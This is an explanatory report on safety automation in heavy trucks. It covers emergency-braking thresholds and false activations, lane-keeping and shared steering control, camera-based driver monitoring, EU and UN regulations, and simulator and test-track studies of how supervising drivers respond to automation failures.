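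The limits apply only on a dry, level, straight road in daylight, without heavy rain or fog, and with a car almost directly in front. They also apply only to trucks without a trailer, a serious gap because long-haul trucks nearly always pull one. In other conditions, UNECE forbids manufacturers from switching the system off or changing its behaviour without good reason, but sets no impact speeds.

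The rule is much less strict for pedestrians. A heavy truck travelling at 20 km/h (12 mph) must avoid a child-sized dummy crossing the road, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the dummy at 49 km/h. Mercedes-Benz Trucks says its system can react to pedestrians and cyclists at up to 60 km/h, but reacting doesn't necessarily mean stopping in time. In October 2026 the European Commission's research centre proposed that vehicles should avoid cars, pedestrians and bicycles at up to 50 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Heavy trucks must already avoid other vehicles at that speed, so for them the proposal would mainly raise the standard for pedestrians and cyclists.

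Regulation 131 covers vehicles ahead in the truck's lane and pedestrians crossing in front of it. Manufacturers are now adding functions for turns and junctions. The older Freightliner side system only warned the driver. Active Sideguard Assist 2, on the European Actros, monitors both sides of the truck and also brakes at speeds up to 20 km/h if the driver ignores its warnings while turning towards the kerb.

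American Cascadias built from January 2027 will brake for a wider range of hazards. Cross Traffic Assist uses radar to detect vehicles crossing the truck's path. When the driver signals left, Active Side Guard Assist 2 also monitors oncoming traffic and can stop the truck before it enters an oncoming vehicle's path. Both systems warn the driver before braking. Crossing traffic is harder to handle than a queue ahead because the software must predict where two moving vehicles will be, and a car may come into view only a second or two before impact.

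New Atlas' *Daimler's newest active safety tech helps big rigs avoid big crashes* is a former truck driver's report on Daimler's demonstrations of these functions at its Oregon test track. Most took place at 40 to 55 mph, with a trailer load that Daimler put at about 30,000 pounds. When a dummy car crossed suddenly in front of the truck, the truck avoided it once and clipped it once. A few runs arranged by the manufacturer can't establish how often the system works, but the run in which the truck clipped the car shows why manufacturers talk about reducing the severity of crashes as well as preventing them.

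### How early the system should act

A system that acts earlier prevents more crashes but also acts more often when nothing is wrong. Seiniger gives several reasons for waiting. A truck's sensors detect vehicles ahead quite well, but the system can't reliably determine what the driver intends and usually has incomplete information about the surroundings. A driver closing on a slow car may be about to change lanes, in which case braking hard would be unnecessary and could endanger the traffic behind.

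Seiniger proposes braking once the driver can no longer avoid the crash by changing lanes. This point comes about one second before impact for cars and two for trucks, and it varies little with speed. The last chance to stop by braking comes earlier as speed increases. At 44 mph (71 km/h), braking at 0.5 g must begin two seconds before impact to stop in time. Below that speed, a truck's system can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still prevent the crash, but above it, waiting that long only makes the collision slower. A truck's poorer maneuverability helps a little, because its system can safely intervene a second earlier than a car's.

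The earlier example of false alarms had ten false warnings for each true one, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Emergency braking needs a far lower rate, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a truck's system judges 50 possible hazards a day, 250 days a year, and the driver fails to respond to a real emergency once every two years. Over 80 trucks and one year, that makes a million judgements and 40 real emergencies. The chance that an activation is real is:

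P(real, given activation) = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here *p* is the share of situations that are real emergencies, *H* is the share of those emergencies the system detects, and *F* is the share of harmless situations in which it brakes. The table shows one detector at three thresholds, and all the numbers are invented. The detector's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is about 5.1 in every row.

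| Threshold | H | F | Emergencies caught | False activations | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 98% | 1 in 1,000 | 39 of 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Middle | 92% | 1 in 10,000 | 37 of 40 | 100 | 27% |
| Late | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 32 of 40 | 10 | 76% |

At the early threshold, the detector is right 99.9% of the time, but 96% of its activations are false, and each truck would brake unnecessarily about once a month. At the late threshold, each truck would brake unnecessarily once in eight years, but the system would miss eight emergencies instead of one.

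Moving from the early threshold to the late one avoids 990 false activations but misses seven more emergencies. The early threshold is therefore better only if a false activation does, on average, less than about 1/140 as much harm as a missed emergency. An unnecessary beep probably does less harm than that, if drivers don't start ignoring the beeps, but unnecessary full braking with a car close behind may do more. This is a good reason for the system to act in stages, with an early threshold for the warning and a late one for full braking.

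The harm also depends on the vehicle. Sudden braking in a city bus can throw standing passengers to the floor. Regulation 131's introduction lists buses with standing passengers among the vehicles for which the benefit of emergency braking is doubtful.

Regulators have given up some crash prevention to limit false activations. According to the same introduction, requiring trucks to avoid collisions up to their top speed would be better for safety, but the rule can't demand this because of the need to avoid false activations. In one test, a truck drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart, and its system must neither warn nor brake. One test can't represent the variety of real roads, so manufacturers must also show in a wider assessment that their systems don't react wrongly in other situations. A UN working group plans to investigate false activations and draft new requirements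 by January 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*.

Too many false activations may also lead drivers to switch the system off. If a truck has an off switch, Regulation 131 requires at least two deliberate actions to use it, and the system must come back on within 15 minutes and whenever the driver restarts the engine. The truck must also display a continuous signal while the system is off, and a warning if the system develops a fault. These display requirements partly put into law Bainbridge's wish for automation to fail obviously, although the warning can appear only for faults the system can detect.

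Better sensors can reduce false activations without making the system miss more emergencies. The first Detroit Assurance system, which used radar alone, only warned the driver. Later versions added partial and then full braking for stationary objects. Version 5.0 combined radar with a camera and could brake for a moving pedestrian, but it couldn't detect one who was standing still. Daimler says Active Brake Assist 6 can detect stationary pedestrians.

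The manufacturer MAN also uses driver-monitoring data to adjust how readily its new emergency braking reacts, according to *IAA Transportation 2026, tutte le novità MAN* (2026). If a real emergency were ten times as likely when the driver was looking away, 28% of activations at the early threshold in those moments would be for real emergencies, up from 4%. The system could then act earlier when the driver is distracted, without intervening early when the driver is attentive.

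Some unnecessary warnings involve a real hazard that the driver has already seen. A driver signalling a right turn may already be waiting for a cyclist to pass. The older Freightliner system didn't report side warnings to fleet managers because, as Daniels, a Daimler product manager, told Today's Trucking, "Sometimes the driver knew the whole time."

### Steering at the lane edge or all the time

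Steering support can also work continuously or only when there is a problem. Volvo Trucks' *Driver support systems* describes both kinds. When the truck strays from its lane, Lane Keeping Assist alerts the driver and helps steer back towards the centre. Pilot Assist steers continuously by following the lane markings, and the driver must keep their hands on the wheel.

Trucks have little room for a late correction. A truck 8.5 feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane has 21 inches on each side. At 65 mph, a truck pointed one degree off course reaches the line in about a second. A car 6 feet wide takes nearly twice as long. If a system waits until the truck is six inches from the line, it has 0.3 seconds to act before the truck crosses. Continuous guidance can correct the error while it is still small, but it also does more of the steering that would otherwise keep the driver engaged.

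In shared control, the driver and the system both act on the wheel at the same time. A simple design uses a motor whose turning force (torque) depends on how far the two disagree:

motor torque = K × (angle the system would choose − actual angle)

*K* is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the system's target angle. If *K* is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the motor pulls with 2 newton metres, or about 2 pounds of force at the rim of an 18-inch wheel. If *K* is five times as high, the driver must resist about 10 pounds. An edge-correction system can keep *K* at zero in the middle of the lane and raise it near the line, while continuous guidance keeps some stiffness across the whole lane.

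Strong steering guidance can bring a drowsy driver's truck back into its lane when weak guidance may not, but it is harder to override and pulls harder in the wrong direction if the system misreads the lane markings. Today's Trucking reported that light pressure on the wheel was enough to override the steering in the older Cascadia. Drivers can also feel what the system is doing through the wheel. When Park's Cascadia could no longer hold a tight curve, the wheel went slack, which was the cue to take over.

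Mueller explains that cooperative steering lets the driver make small adjustments within the lane without switching the system off. Without it, a driver who steers a foot to the left to give a broken-down car more room may have to reactivate the system each time, and might think it is still steering after it has stopped. Drivers may also learn to leave the wheel alone, which a supervising driver shouldn't do. Mueller is mainly describing cars. A truck has less room within its lane, but its driver has as much reason to move over for people on the shoulder.

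### Who is guarding whom

Emergency braking and edge correction can give a driver some protection even when the driver is completely inattentive. Daimler Truck North America states that all its Detroit Assurance responses depend on "attentive, professionally trained drivers". That description fits emergency braking poorly, because the system brakes fully only after the driver has failed to react.

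With partial automation, the driver supervises the system, so the design has to keep the driver attentive for hours, whereas emergency braking needs only a few seconds of sensor data.

The older Freightliner could switch between these arrangements. If the driver kept their hands off the wheel and ignored the warnings, the truck turned off continuous lane keeping but left lane-departure protection on. The driver then had to steer again, with the system as backup. This makes sense if the driver was careless, but it is a poor response to an unconscious driver.

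A truck's layers of protection may also be less separate than they look. Regulation 131 lets a manufacturer suspend or alter emergency braking, without telling the driver, while an automated driving function controls the truck's speed, provided the truck remains at least as good at avoiding collisions. This prevents two programs from competing for the brakes, but it can also leave the same system responsible for both driving and emergency braking. Even if emergency braking stays on, it may share a radar and camera with cruise control, so both may miss the same stopped trailer, leaving the driver as the only independent check.

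### How truck drivers shaped the HALC system

The German project HALC, short for "HighwayAssist with Lane Change", developed a Level 2 system that controls a truck's speed and steering on highways and can change lanes. *Human-Centred Development of SAE-2 Automation for Truck Driving* (Käthner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team, mostly from the German Aerospace Center, designed it. They began with 160 use cases that specified what the truck should do in particular traffic situations, based on a trucking company's daily work, typical dangerous events and the limits of the available technology.

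The researchers then tested 27 people with truck licences in a simulator, using four scenarios of about 15 minutes each. Participants drove by hand without distraction in two scenarios, and supervised the automation while playing a game on a tablet in the other two. Each scenario ended with a danger that required them to intervene, and in one condition the automation failed without a warning. Some participants missed the danger entirely, although they had been told this could happen. Others had difficulty taking back control.

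The researchers concluded that most of the collisions would not have happened if drivers had been unable to turn their heads away from the road. They added a camera-based head tracker to prevent drivers from turning away completely. The experiment can't isolate the effect of automation, because only the drivers using automation had a game to play, but it does show what can happen when a supervising driver is heavily distracted. Head tracking is a limited remedy, since a driver can face forward while looking down at a phone or thinking about something else.

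The simulator results also supported leaving the decision to change lanes with the driver. The driver must start the manoeuvre, and the truck carries it out only if the driver has looked at the mirror and the sensors have detected nothing in the target lane. By contrast, either the driver or the system can start emergency braking alone. The difference makes sense because failing to brake for a queue is dangerous, while staying in the lane is usually safe. Requiring the driver and the system to agree makes a wrong lane change less likely, provided the driver actually checks the mirror and doesn't just glance at it out of habit to satisfy the camera.

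Six professional truck drivers helped design the displays and controls. They watched a simulated drive and discussed what worked and what didn't. The researchers changed the design on the spot and asked again, then repeated the process twice more. As a result, drivers use one system instead of separate functions for cruise control, lane centring and lane changes. This should make it easier to know what the truck is doing, though the drivers were judging a demonstration without faults or disturbances. Their average age was just under 30, so older drivers with decades of manual experience may want something different.

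## How a vehicle checks the driver's attention and responds when it lapses

Unlike the HALC team's head tracker, newer monitoring systems also follow the driver's eyes. In all of these systems, a sensor measures something the driver's body is doing, and software estimates from it whether the driver is paying attention.

### Hands, head, eyes and eyelids

The simplest check is for hands on the steering wheel. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK's transport department, explains that systems usually detect hands through the steering motor, which meets slight resistance when someone is holding the wheel. The computer needs time to establish that nobody is holding it, so the first warning comes late. The check is also easy to fool. Drivers have pressed a thigh against the wheel or fixed a ball to it, and an occasional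 nudge is often enough to cancel the warnings.

Carsten and colleagues prefer touch sensors in the steering wheel rim. One manufacturer says its sensor can distinguish a full grip from a palm or a finger and respond within half a second. But a driver with one hand on the wheel could be holding a phone in the other, which even a perfect touch sensor would not detect.

Railways have dealt with this problem for longer. If a train driver doesn't operate any control for a set time, an alarm sounds and then the train brakes. Operating a control shows that the driver is awake and responsive, but not that they are watching the track. Carsten and colleagues doubt that this system would work on the road, where frequent requests to respond would annoy drivers and take their attention off the traffic.

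Cameras monitor attention more directly by tracking where the driver is looking. They often use near-infrared light to illuminate the driver's face at night without dazzling them. The software finds the face, then locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses the arrangement of those points to work out the direction of the head, and the position of the pupils to work out where the eyes are pointing relative to the head. Together these give the driver's line of sight, which the software compares with a map of the windscreen, mirrors and controls. A timer runs while the driver is looking somewhere that doesn't count as watching the road. If the camera loses track of the eyes, the software relies on the direction of the head alone.

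Even a small error in the angle can make the system confuse the top of the dashboard with the bottom of the windscreen. If the dashboard is 80 cm from the driver's eyes, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated point by 7 cm.

Drowsiness takes longer to judge than distraction because a single slow blink is weak evidence of it. A widely used measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time, over a minute or more, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Six closures of 1.5 seconds each in one minute would give a PERCLOS of 15%.

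Drowsiness warnings, which the EU also requires on new vehicles, can work without a camera by counting how often the vehicle strays from the middle of its lane. This makes sense when the driver is steering, but with lane centring on, the count mostly measures how well the system steers. A truck could hold its lane perfectly while its driver fell asleep. The attention of a driver who is supervising the system therefore needs to be checked more directly than that of a driver who steers by hand.

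### What the camera gets wrong

Sunglasses can hide the eyes, the steering wheel can block the camera's view, and bright sunlight can overexpose the image. Poor calibration shifts every estimate. Extra cameras would help with blocked views, but they cost more and need more computing power. Carsten and colleagues knew of no vehicle on the market that had extra cameras in 2023.

Jan Souman, a human-factors scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, adds posture to the list. In TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), Souman says designers have mostly built these systems for drivers of average size in common situations. Monitoring is harder in trucks because their seats often ride on air suspension, which moves the driver's head up and down relative to a camera fixed to the dashboard. Truck drivers also sit high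 and look steeply down through a deep windscreen to check for people close to the cab, which software designed for a car could mistake for looking at their lap.

The most serious limitation is that a driver can look at a stopped trailer without registering it, which even perfect eye tracking would not detect. Crash researchers call this "looked but failed to see". Mental distraction also changes where people look. In one motorway experiment that Carsten and colleagues describe, drivers who had to remember a series of sounds looked around less and stared more at the centre of the road, which a simple gaze monitor would rate as excellent attention.

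Vehicle manufacturers told the European Commission's working group that current technology couldn't detect too little eye movement, which software could otherwise treat as a warning sign. An attentive truck driver on an empty road at night also has little reason to look around. TNO is researching how to infer a driver's awareness from eye movements and other behaviour, though Souman expects some uncertainty to remain.

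### The EU's distraction warning

Every new truck and bus in the EU must now warn a driver who looks down for too long. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the rule has covered new models since 7 July 2024 and all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. It applies whether or not the vehicle has partial automation, so it mainly concerns drivers who are steering for themselves.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require the warning after at most 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h or more, and after at most 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds to either limit in difficult conditions they have declared in advance, which could include poor light or something about the driver's appearance.

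| Speed | Longest glance before a warning | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 49 km/h (30 mph) | 6 s | 82 m (268 ft) |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 3.5 s | 49 m (159 ft) |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 3.5 s | 78 m (255 ft) |
| 80 km/h, difficult conditions | 5 s | 111 m (365 ft) |

A truck at 80 km/h can therefore cover 78 metres before the warning sounds. If the driver then takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 0.5 g, the truck stops 161 metres (530 feet) from where the driver first looked down. The table also shows that, because of the two limits, a truck just under 50 km/h can travel slightly further before the warning than a truck at 80 km/h. The slower truck is also more likely to be near pedestrians.

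A shorter limit would bring more warnings. A contact at SmartEye, which makes monitoring systems, told Carsten and colleagues that truck drivers found a 2-second limit annoying. The remark came from a conversation, not a study, but it is one of the few pieces of evidence from trucks. The reviewers suggested 3 seconds, while manufacturers were pushing for a longer limit.

The rule defines looking down as looking more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. For heavy vehicles, the European Commission lets manufacturers use a separate reference point for the driver's eyes, 1.16 metres above the heel of the accelerator foot. The rule excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them, as well as anything more than 55 degrees to either side, although manufacturers can choose to include some of these areas. Excluding the glass suits trucks, because a driver checking for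 a cyclist beside the cab shouldn't get a warning. But because of the margin, a driver could watch a video on a phone mounted at the bottom of the windscreen without triggering the warning.

Repeated short glances at the road are another gap. A flicker of the eyes must not reset the clock, but the manufacturer decides how long the driver must look at the road to reset it. If half a second is enough, a driver could repeatedly look down for 3 seconds and up for half a second, looking away 86% of the time without ever getting the required warning.

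The official spot check is fairly easy to pass. It needs only one test driver, who looks at up to 14 kinds of place in the cab, such as a knee or the gear shifter, at two speeds. The driver has no glasses, hat, beard or moustache, unless the manufacturer chooses otherwise. If the system misses a glance, the check can be repeated up to twice. A system that randomly missed one long glance in five would miss three in a row at a given point only once in 125 times, and would pass all 28 checks about 80% of the time. Manufacturers must also submit their own evidence from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers, so the rigour of the overall assessment depends heavily on how closely the authorities examine that evidence.

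Drivers can switch the distraction warning off, and it stays off until they next switch on the ignition. Automatic emergency braking must come back on within 15 minutes. The difference is reasonable if distraction warnings annoy drivers more often, but it means a long-haul driver could silence them for hours.

The EU's rules on driver distraction and drowsiness now have UN versions, so countries outside the EU can adopt the same requirements. The distraction rule, UN Regulation 183, passed in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

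### What happens when a supervising driver looks away

Manufacturers may turn off the distraction warning while a Level 2 system is running, provided the system has suitable monitoring of its own. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets requirements for that monitoring. The regulation applies to all classes of passenger and goods vehicle, from cars to heavy trucks and buses, but it doesn't require partial automation or cover steering systems approved only under the older UN Regulation 79. The United States does not apply it.

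The system may start only when the driver is seated and belted and the monitoring can work. It must check both the driver's hands and eyes, using head direction when it can't determine the gaze or when head direction shows inattention sooner. If the camera temporarily loses sight of the driver's eyes, the system may keep steering but must not take the vehicle out of its lane.

When the driver looks away, the system has to respond in stages. The table gives the latest time allowed for each stage and how far a truck at 80 km/h would have travelled by then.

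| Time since the driver looked away | Distance at 80 km/h | Latest required response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 111 m (365 ft) | A visual request to look at the road, normally with sound or vibration |
| 8 s | 178 m (583 ft) | A stronger request that must include sound or vibration |
| 13 s | 289 m (948 ft) | An alert telling the driver to take back control immediately |
| 18 s | 400 m (1,312 ft) | The start of an automatic safe stop |

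A separate sequence applies when the driver lets go of the wheel. The vehicle must show a visual request to hold it after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. It must follow with sound or vibration within another 10 seconds, and with the safe stop within 10 more. Manufacturers can make the system respond sooner or skip stages.

The 5-second limit is surprisingly long. A driver steering by hand at 80 km/h gets a warning after looking down for 3.5 seconds, but when the truck is steering itself, the warning may come 1.5 seconds later. If supervising makes people less attentive, the limit should be shorter. Regulation 171 is stricter in other ways. It counts glances in any direction away from the driving task, including at the dashboard, and requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances. A manufacturer could also leave the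 EU distraction warning on while the truck steers itself, so that the driver has the benefit of both systems.

The sequence is a clear improvement on Regulation 79. As Carsten and colleagues describe it, the older rule allows 15 seconds with hands off the wheel before a visual warning, 15 more before an audible one, and another 30 before the steering assistance switches off. At 80 km/h, a truck covers 1.3 kilometres in that minute. If the driver is asleep when the assistance switches off, nobody is steering. The last stage matters because research from the United States and Australia shows that many drivers react slowly to these warnings and some don't react at all.

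Under Regulation 171, the truck keeps steering while it slows down. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, stopping from 80 km/h takes another 11 seconds and 123 metres. The whole sequence, from the driver looking away to the truck stopping, could take 29 seconds and cover more than half a kilometre. Automatic emergency braking must stay available throughout, because UNECE forbids Level 2 systems from suppressing it. This condition is stricter than the one Regulation 131 sets for automated driving functions.

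Where the truck stops also matters. A system that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway, if it can do so safely. A simpler system may stop in its current lane. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025 with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. The public versions of Tesla's crash reports don't explain why the cars stopped, so these may not have been safe stops, but the crashes show how dangerous a stationary vehicle on a freeway can be.

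A driver who is repeatedly inattentive is locked out of the system. The lockout is compulsory only after the system has started more than one safe stop on the same trip, and it ends when the driver restarts the vehicle. Fleets could set a stricter rule, such as a lockout for the rest of the shift. Lockouts are common in cars. In an IIHS survey of American drivers cited by Carsten and colleagues, 44% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 38% of users of Tesla's Autopilot had been locked out.

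### How IIHS rates the safeguards in cars

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 171, and IIHS has tried to fill the gap by publishing ratings. According to Mueller, whose research formed the basis of the ratings, they assess driver monitoring, escalating attention alerts and fail-safe procedures, among other things. To earn the top rating of "good", a system has to check both gaze and hands, use more than one kind of alert, slow the vehicle if the driver doesn't respond, and then stay off for the rest of the drive. IIHS also requires the driver to start or confirm every lane change, and the system must not work if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or turned off emergency braking.

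IIHS published its first results in March 2024. It rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", two "marginal", one (Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive) "acceptable" and none "good". Different systems failed on different criteria, and at least one did well in each category, so the weaknesses came more from manufacturers' choices than from limits of the technology.

The vehicles tested were passenger cars and a light pickup, so the results don't show how well heavy trucks monitor their drivers. The ratings also measure only whether a vehicle has the safeguards and don't measure whether it crashes less.

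### Should drivers be allowed to let go?

The original Regulation 171 required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Amendments in force since September 2025 let systems skip the hands-on request in some conditions and start manoeuvres themselves. A further set, adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), lets systems on motorways start manoeuvres, such as overtaking, while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On other roads, including city streets, systems may start manoeuvres while the driver holds the wheel. The June 2026 amendments also strengthen driver monitoring and require manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authorities.

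UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has also proposed allowing hands-free use at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. According to the summary of the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), these roads have a physical barrier or other separation between directions of traffic and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. The system would have to prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least 7 seconds before the highway-like road ended. A truck at 80 km/h travels 156 metres in that time. The working party sent the proposal for a vote in November 2026.

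The case for hands-free use is that the eyes are a better guide to attention than the hands. If a hands-on system relies on steering resistance, the driver can pass its check by nudging the wheel occasionally. The manufacturers' hands-free systems that Carsten and colleagues reviewed all monitored the driver's eyes with a camera, worked only on mapped roads, and used sound from the first warning. Good monitoring may make a hands-free driver safer than a poorly monitored driver with a hand on the wheel.

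A system can check both the driver's eyes and hands. Carsten and colleagues conclude that, with the same camera watching, drivers are probably less attentive when they let go of the wheel. People tend to look at what they need for what they are doing, and a person who isn't steering needs less information from the road. They acknowledge that few studies directly compare hands-on and hands-off driving, and that the evidence comes from North American cars.

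The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, similarly objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the main safeguard in the new rules is a check that the driver is looking ahead, which can't establish that the driver's mind is on the road. UNECE concedes in the introduction to Regulation 171 that cameras can't establish this. Monitoring also failed to prevent fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford cars with hands-free steering.

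Governments disagree too. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that hands-free use and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had checked that the earlier versions were safe before extending them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the task force replied that each set of amendments added new uses and wasn't meant to fix safety problems in the previous set, but didn't say whether anyone had checked. The working party's chair said only that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from any country would be welcome.

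The argument for keeping a hand on the wheel is stronger for trucks than for cars. A drifting truck reaches the lane line sooner, and a driver whose hands are in their lap loses some of that time reaching for the wheel. Keeping hold is a small burden by comparison. Drivers might find it tiring over a whole shift, but shared control could relieve some of the effort while keeping their hands on the wheel and their attention on driving.

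### Cameras in the cab

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can also record other things the driver does in the cab, where many long-haul drivers eat and sleep as well as work. Drivers may reasonably fear that an employer will use the footage to discipline them, or that a system will wrongly classify them as distracted and the error will count against them after a crash.

The EU rule partly addresses this objection. The European Commission bars the distraction warning system from identifying the driver, for example by recognising their face. The system must also work as a closed loop and continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function. It can estimate where the driver is looking, sound a warning and discard the image without anyone seeing it.

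These limits apply only to the required warning system, not to cameras that fleets use to record video for driver coaching. Drivers have no easy way to check where the images go. General data-protection law still applies in the EU. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to explain how users can manage their privacy, but a company driver may have little say in the settings.

Deleting everything also has a drawback, because a brief record of the driver's gaze and the system's warnings could help investigators find out why a crash happened and could clear a driver who was watching the road. A list of times and gaze directions would provide most of this evidence, so the record wouldn't need to include video. Drivers who don't trust the monitoring can still defeat it with glasses designed to block eye tracking, which Carsten and colleagues note are easy to buy online.

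## What simulator and test-track experiments show

To test whether drivers will step in when the automation makes a mistake, researchers make it fail on purpose, in a simulator or on a closed track. Eye tracking can't establish this because it only shows where drivers are looking. Researchers can give the same people two systems in varying order, or assign people to systems at random, so that a difference in the results comes from the system and not from the kind of driver who chooses to buy it. Most of the evidence comes from cars, but a Swedish test-track study used a real truck.

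### A motorcycle the system doesn't detect

George and colleagues tested whether the way a driver and a system divide the steering affects how well the driver catches an error. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove a simulated car on a two-way rural road. The car kept to 50 km/h automatically, so they could only steer. On each run of about 100 seconds, the car overtook slower vehicles through gaps in the oncoming traffic. At some point the system steered towards a motorcycle, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle. No alarm sounded, and the car would hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened.

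Each participant made four runs with shared control and four with traded control, where either the driver or the system steered, but never both at once. Under traded control, the system stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel with more than about a fifth of a pound of force. It gradually resumed steering once the driver had eased off for a second.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large difference. Their shortest time to collision with the motorcycle was about a third of a standard deviation longer. They also intervened more often and never had to pull as hard on the wheel. The results cover these margins rather than collisions, so they don't show how many crashes shared control would prevent.

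Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they counted a reaction as starting when the driver and the system pushed the wheel in opposite directions. A driver with a firm grip could meet that definition as soon as the system turned towards the motorcycle, without noticing anything. The count of interventions has the same problem. Time to collision doesn't have this problem, and it also favoured shared control, but by much less. Still, a grip that resists a wrong turn is useful even if the driver isn't paying attention.

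Afterwards, drivers rated shared control higher for how much control they had and how well they worked with the car. Four said it took some effort to readjust to abrupt takeovers. One felt less responsible under traded control because they had stopped steering, and another felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel had forced them into certain moves.

On average, though, drivers felt highly responsible in both conditions, and telling them beforehand that they had to intervene seems to have been enough to produce that feeling. This matters for the argument that an answerable driver will also be attentive, because drivers felt about equally responsible with both systems even though their reaction times were quite different. Those who reacted later even tended to feel more in control, perhaps because a late reaction needs a bigger correction. A driver's sense of being in charge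 is therefore a poor guide to how well they are supervising.

### Eyes on the object, hands on the wheel

The Delft drivers met eight failures in about 14 minutes, so they had good reason to expect the next one. Researchers at Volvo Cars staged a single failure after half an hour of smooth driving in a real car. Their paper, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an object in their lane while looking at it.

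Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined recordings of those 76 drivers to establish what each did and when. The drivers had followed another car at up to 70 km/h while a person in the back seat simulated highly reliable automation. The researchers had told them the system had limits, including objects in the lane, and reminded them to watch the road if they looked away too much. The car in front then swerved, revealing a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. The test car neither warned the driver nor braked.

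| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about hands | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Told to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Drivers typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, having glimpsed it over a crest before the car in front hid it again. Most then did nothing until the last second or two. Nearly half of those who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it. The reminders got drivers to look at the road but evidently did not make them understand that they needed to act.

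The link with trust is less certain than the table suggests. Drivers rated their trust when they already knew whether they had crashed, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association. The finding about hands is also imprecise because the groups were so small. The hands-on rule could plausibly have cut the crash rate by 17 percentage points or raised it by 25. All 76 drivers used automation, so the trials don't show how many would have hit the object without it.

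Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism. An object in the driver's path appears to grow as it gets closer, and a driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more of this growth before acting. The angle the object takes up in the driver's view grows at roughly this rate:

rate of growth = width × closing speed ÷ distance²

At 65 mph, a truck driver has to start reacting 130 metres from a stopped vehicle, compared with 105 metres for a car driver. The vehicle's image grows only about two-thirds as fast at 130 metres as at 105, so a truck driver who waits for a visual cue that would be just early enough in a car will react too late. In the Volvo scenario, even a truck driver who reacted promptly would have had to swerve, because a loaded truck at 70 km/h needs about 68 metres to stop, including a 1.5-second reaction.

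### Seeing a hazard early and acting late

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared supervising automation with driving manually, which the Volvo trials had not done. In a University of Leeds simulator, a Jaguar inside a moving dome, 48 drivers each made four trips of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph. They drove manually on two trips and supervised hands-off partial automation on the other two. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across it. The drivers knew that the automation couldn't respond to any hazard.

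When a real hazard developed, drivers first looked at it equally early whether they were steering by hand or supervising, but they braked or steered 0.64 to 1.05 seconds later when supervising. For example, when a pedestrian stepped out from the left, drivers steering by hand typically reacted about half a second before the danger arose, while supervising drivers reacted about 0.4 seconds after it. When steering by hand, drivers were also more likely to respond to pedestrians who approached the road but stopped at the edge.

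The instructions may explain some of the delay. Lee and colleagues told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which discouraged them from braking early, as a cautious driver might otherwise have done. They also counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a reaction, so some ordinary manual steering may have been recorded as an early response.

The same delays would matter far more in a loaded truck at highway speed. The truck's total stopping distance at 65 mph is 425 feet, so if an obstacle were that far away and supervision added the delay that Lee and colleagues measured, the truck would not stop in time.

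| Hazard in the experiment | Added delay | Added distance at 65 mph | Truck's speed on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.64 s | 61 ft (19 m) | 30 mph (49 km/h) |
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.97 s | 92 ft (28 m) | 37 mph (60 km/h) |
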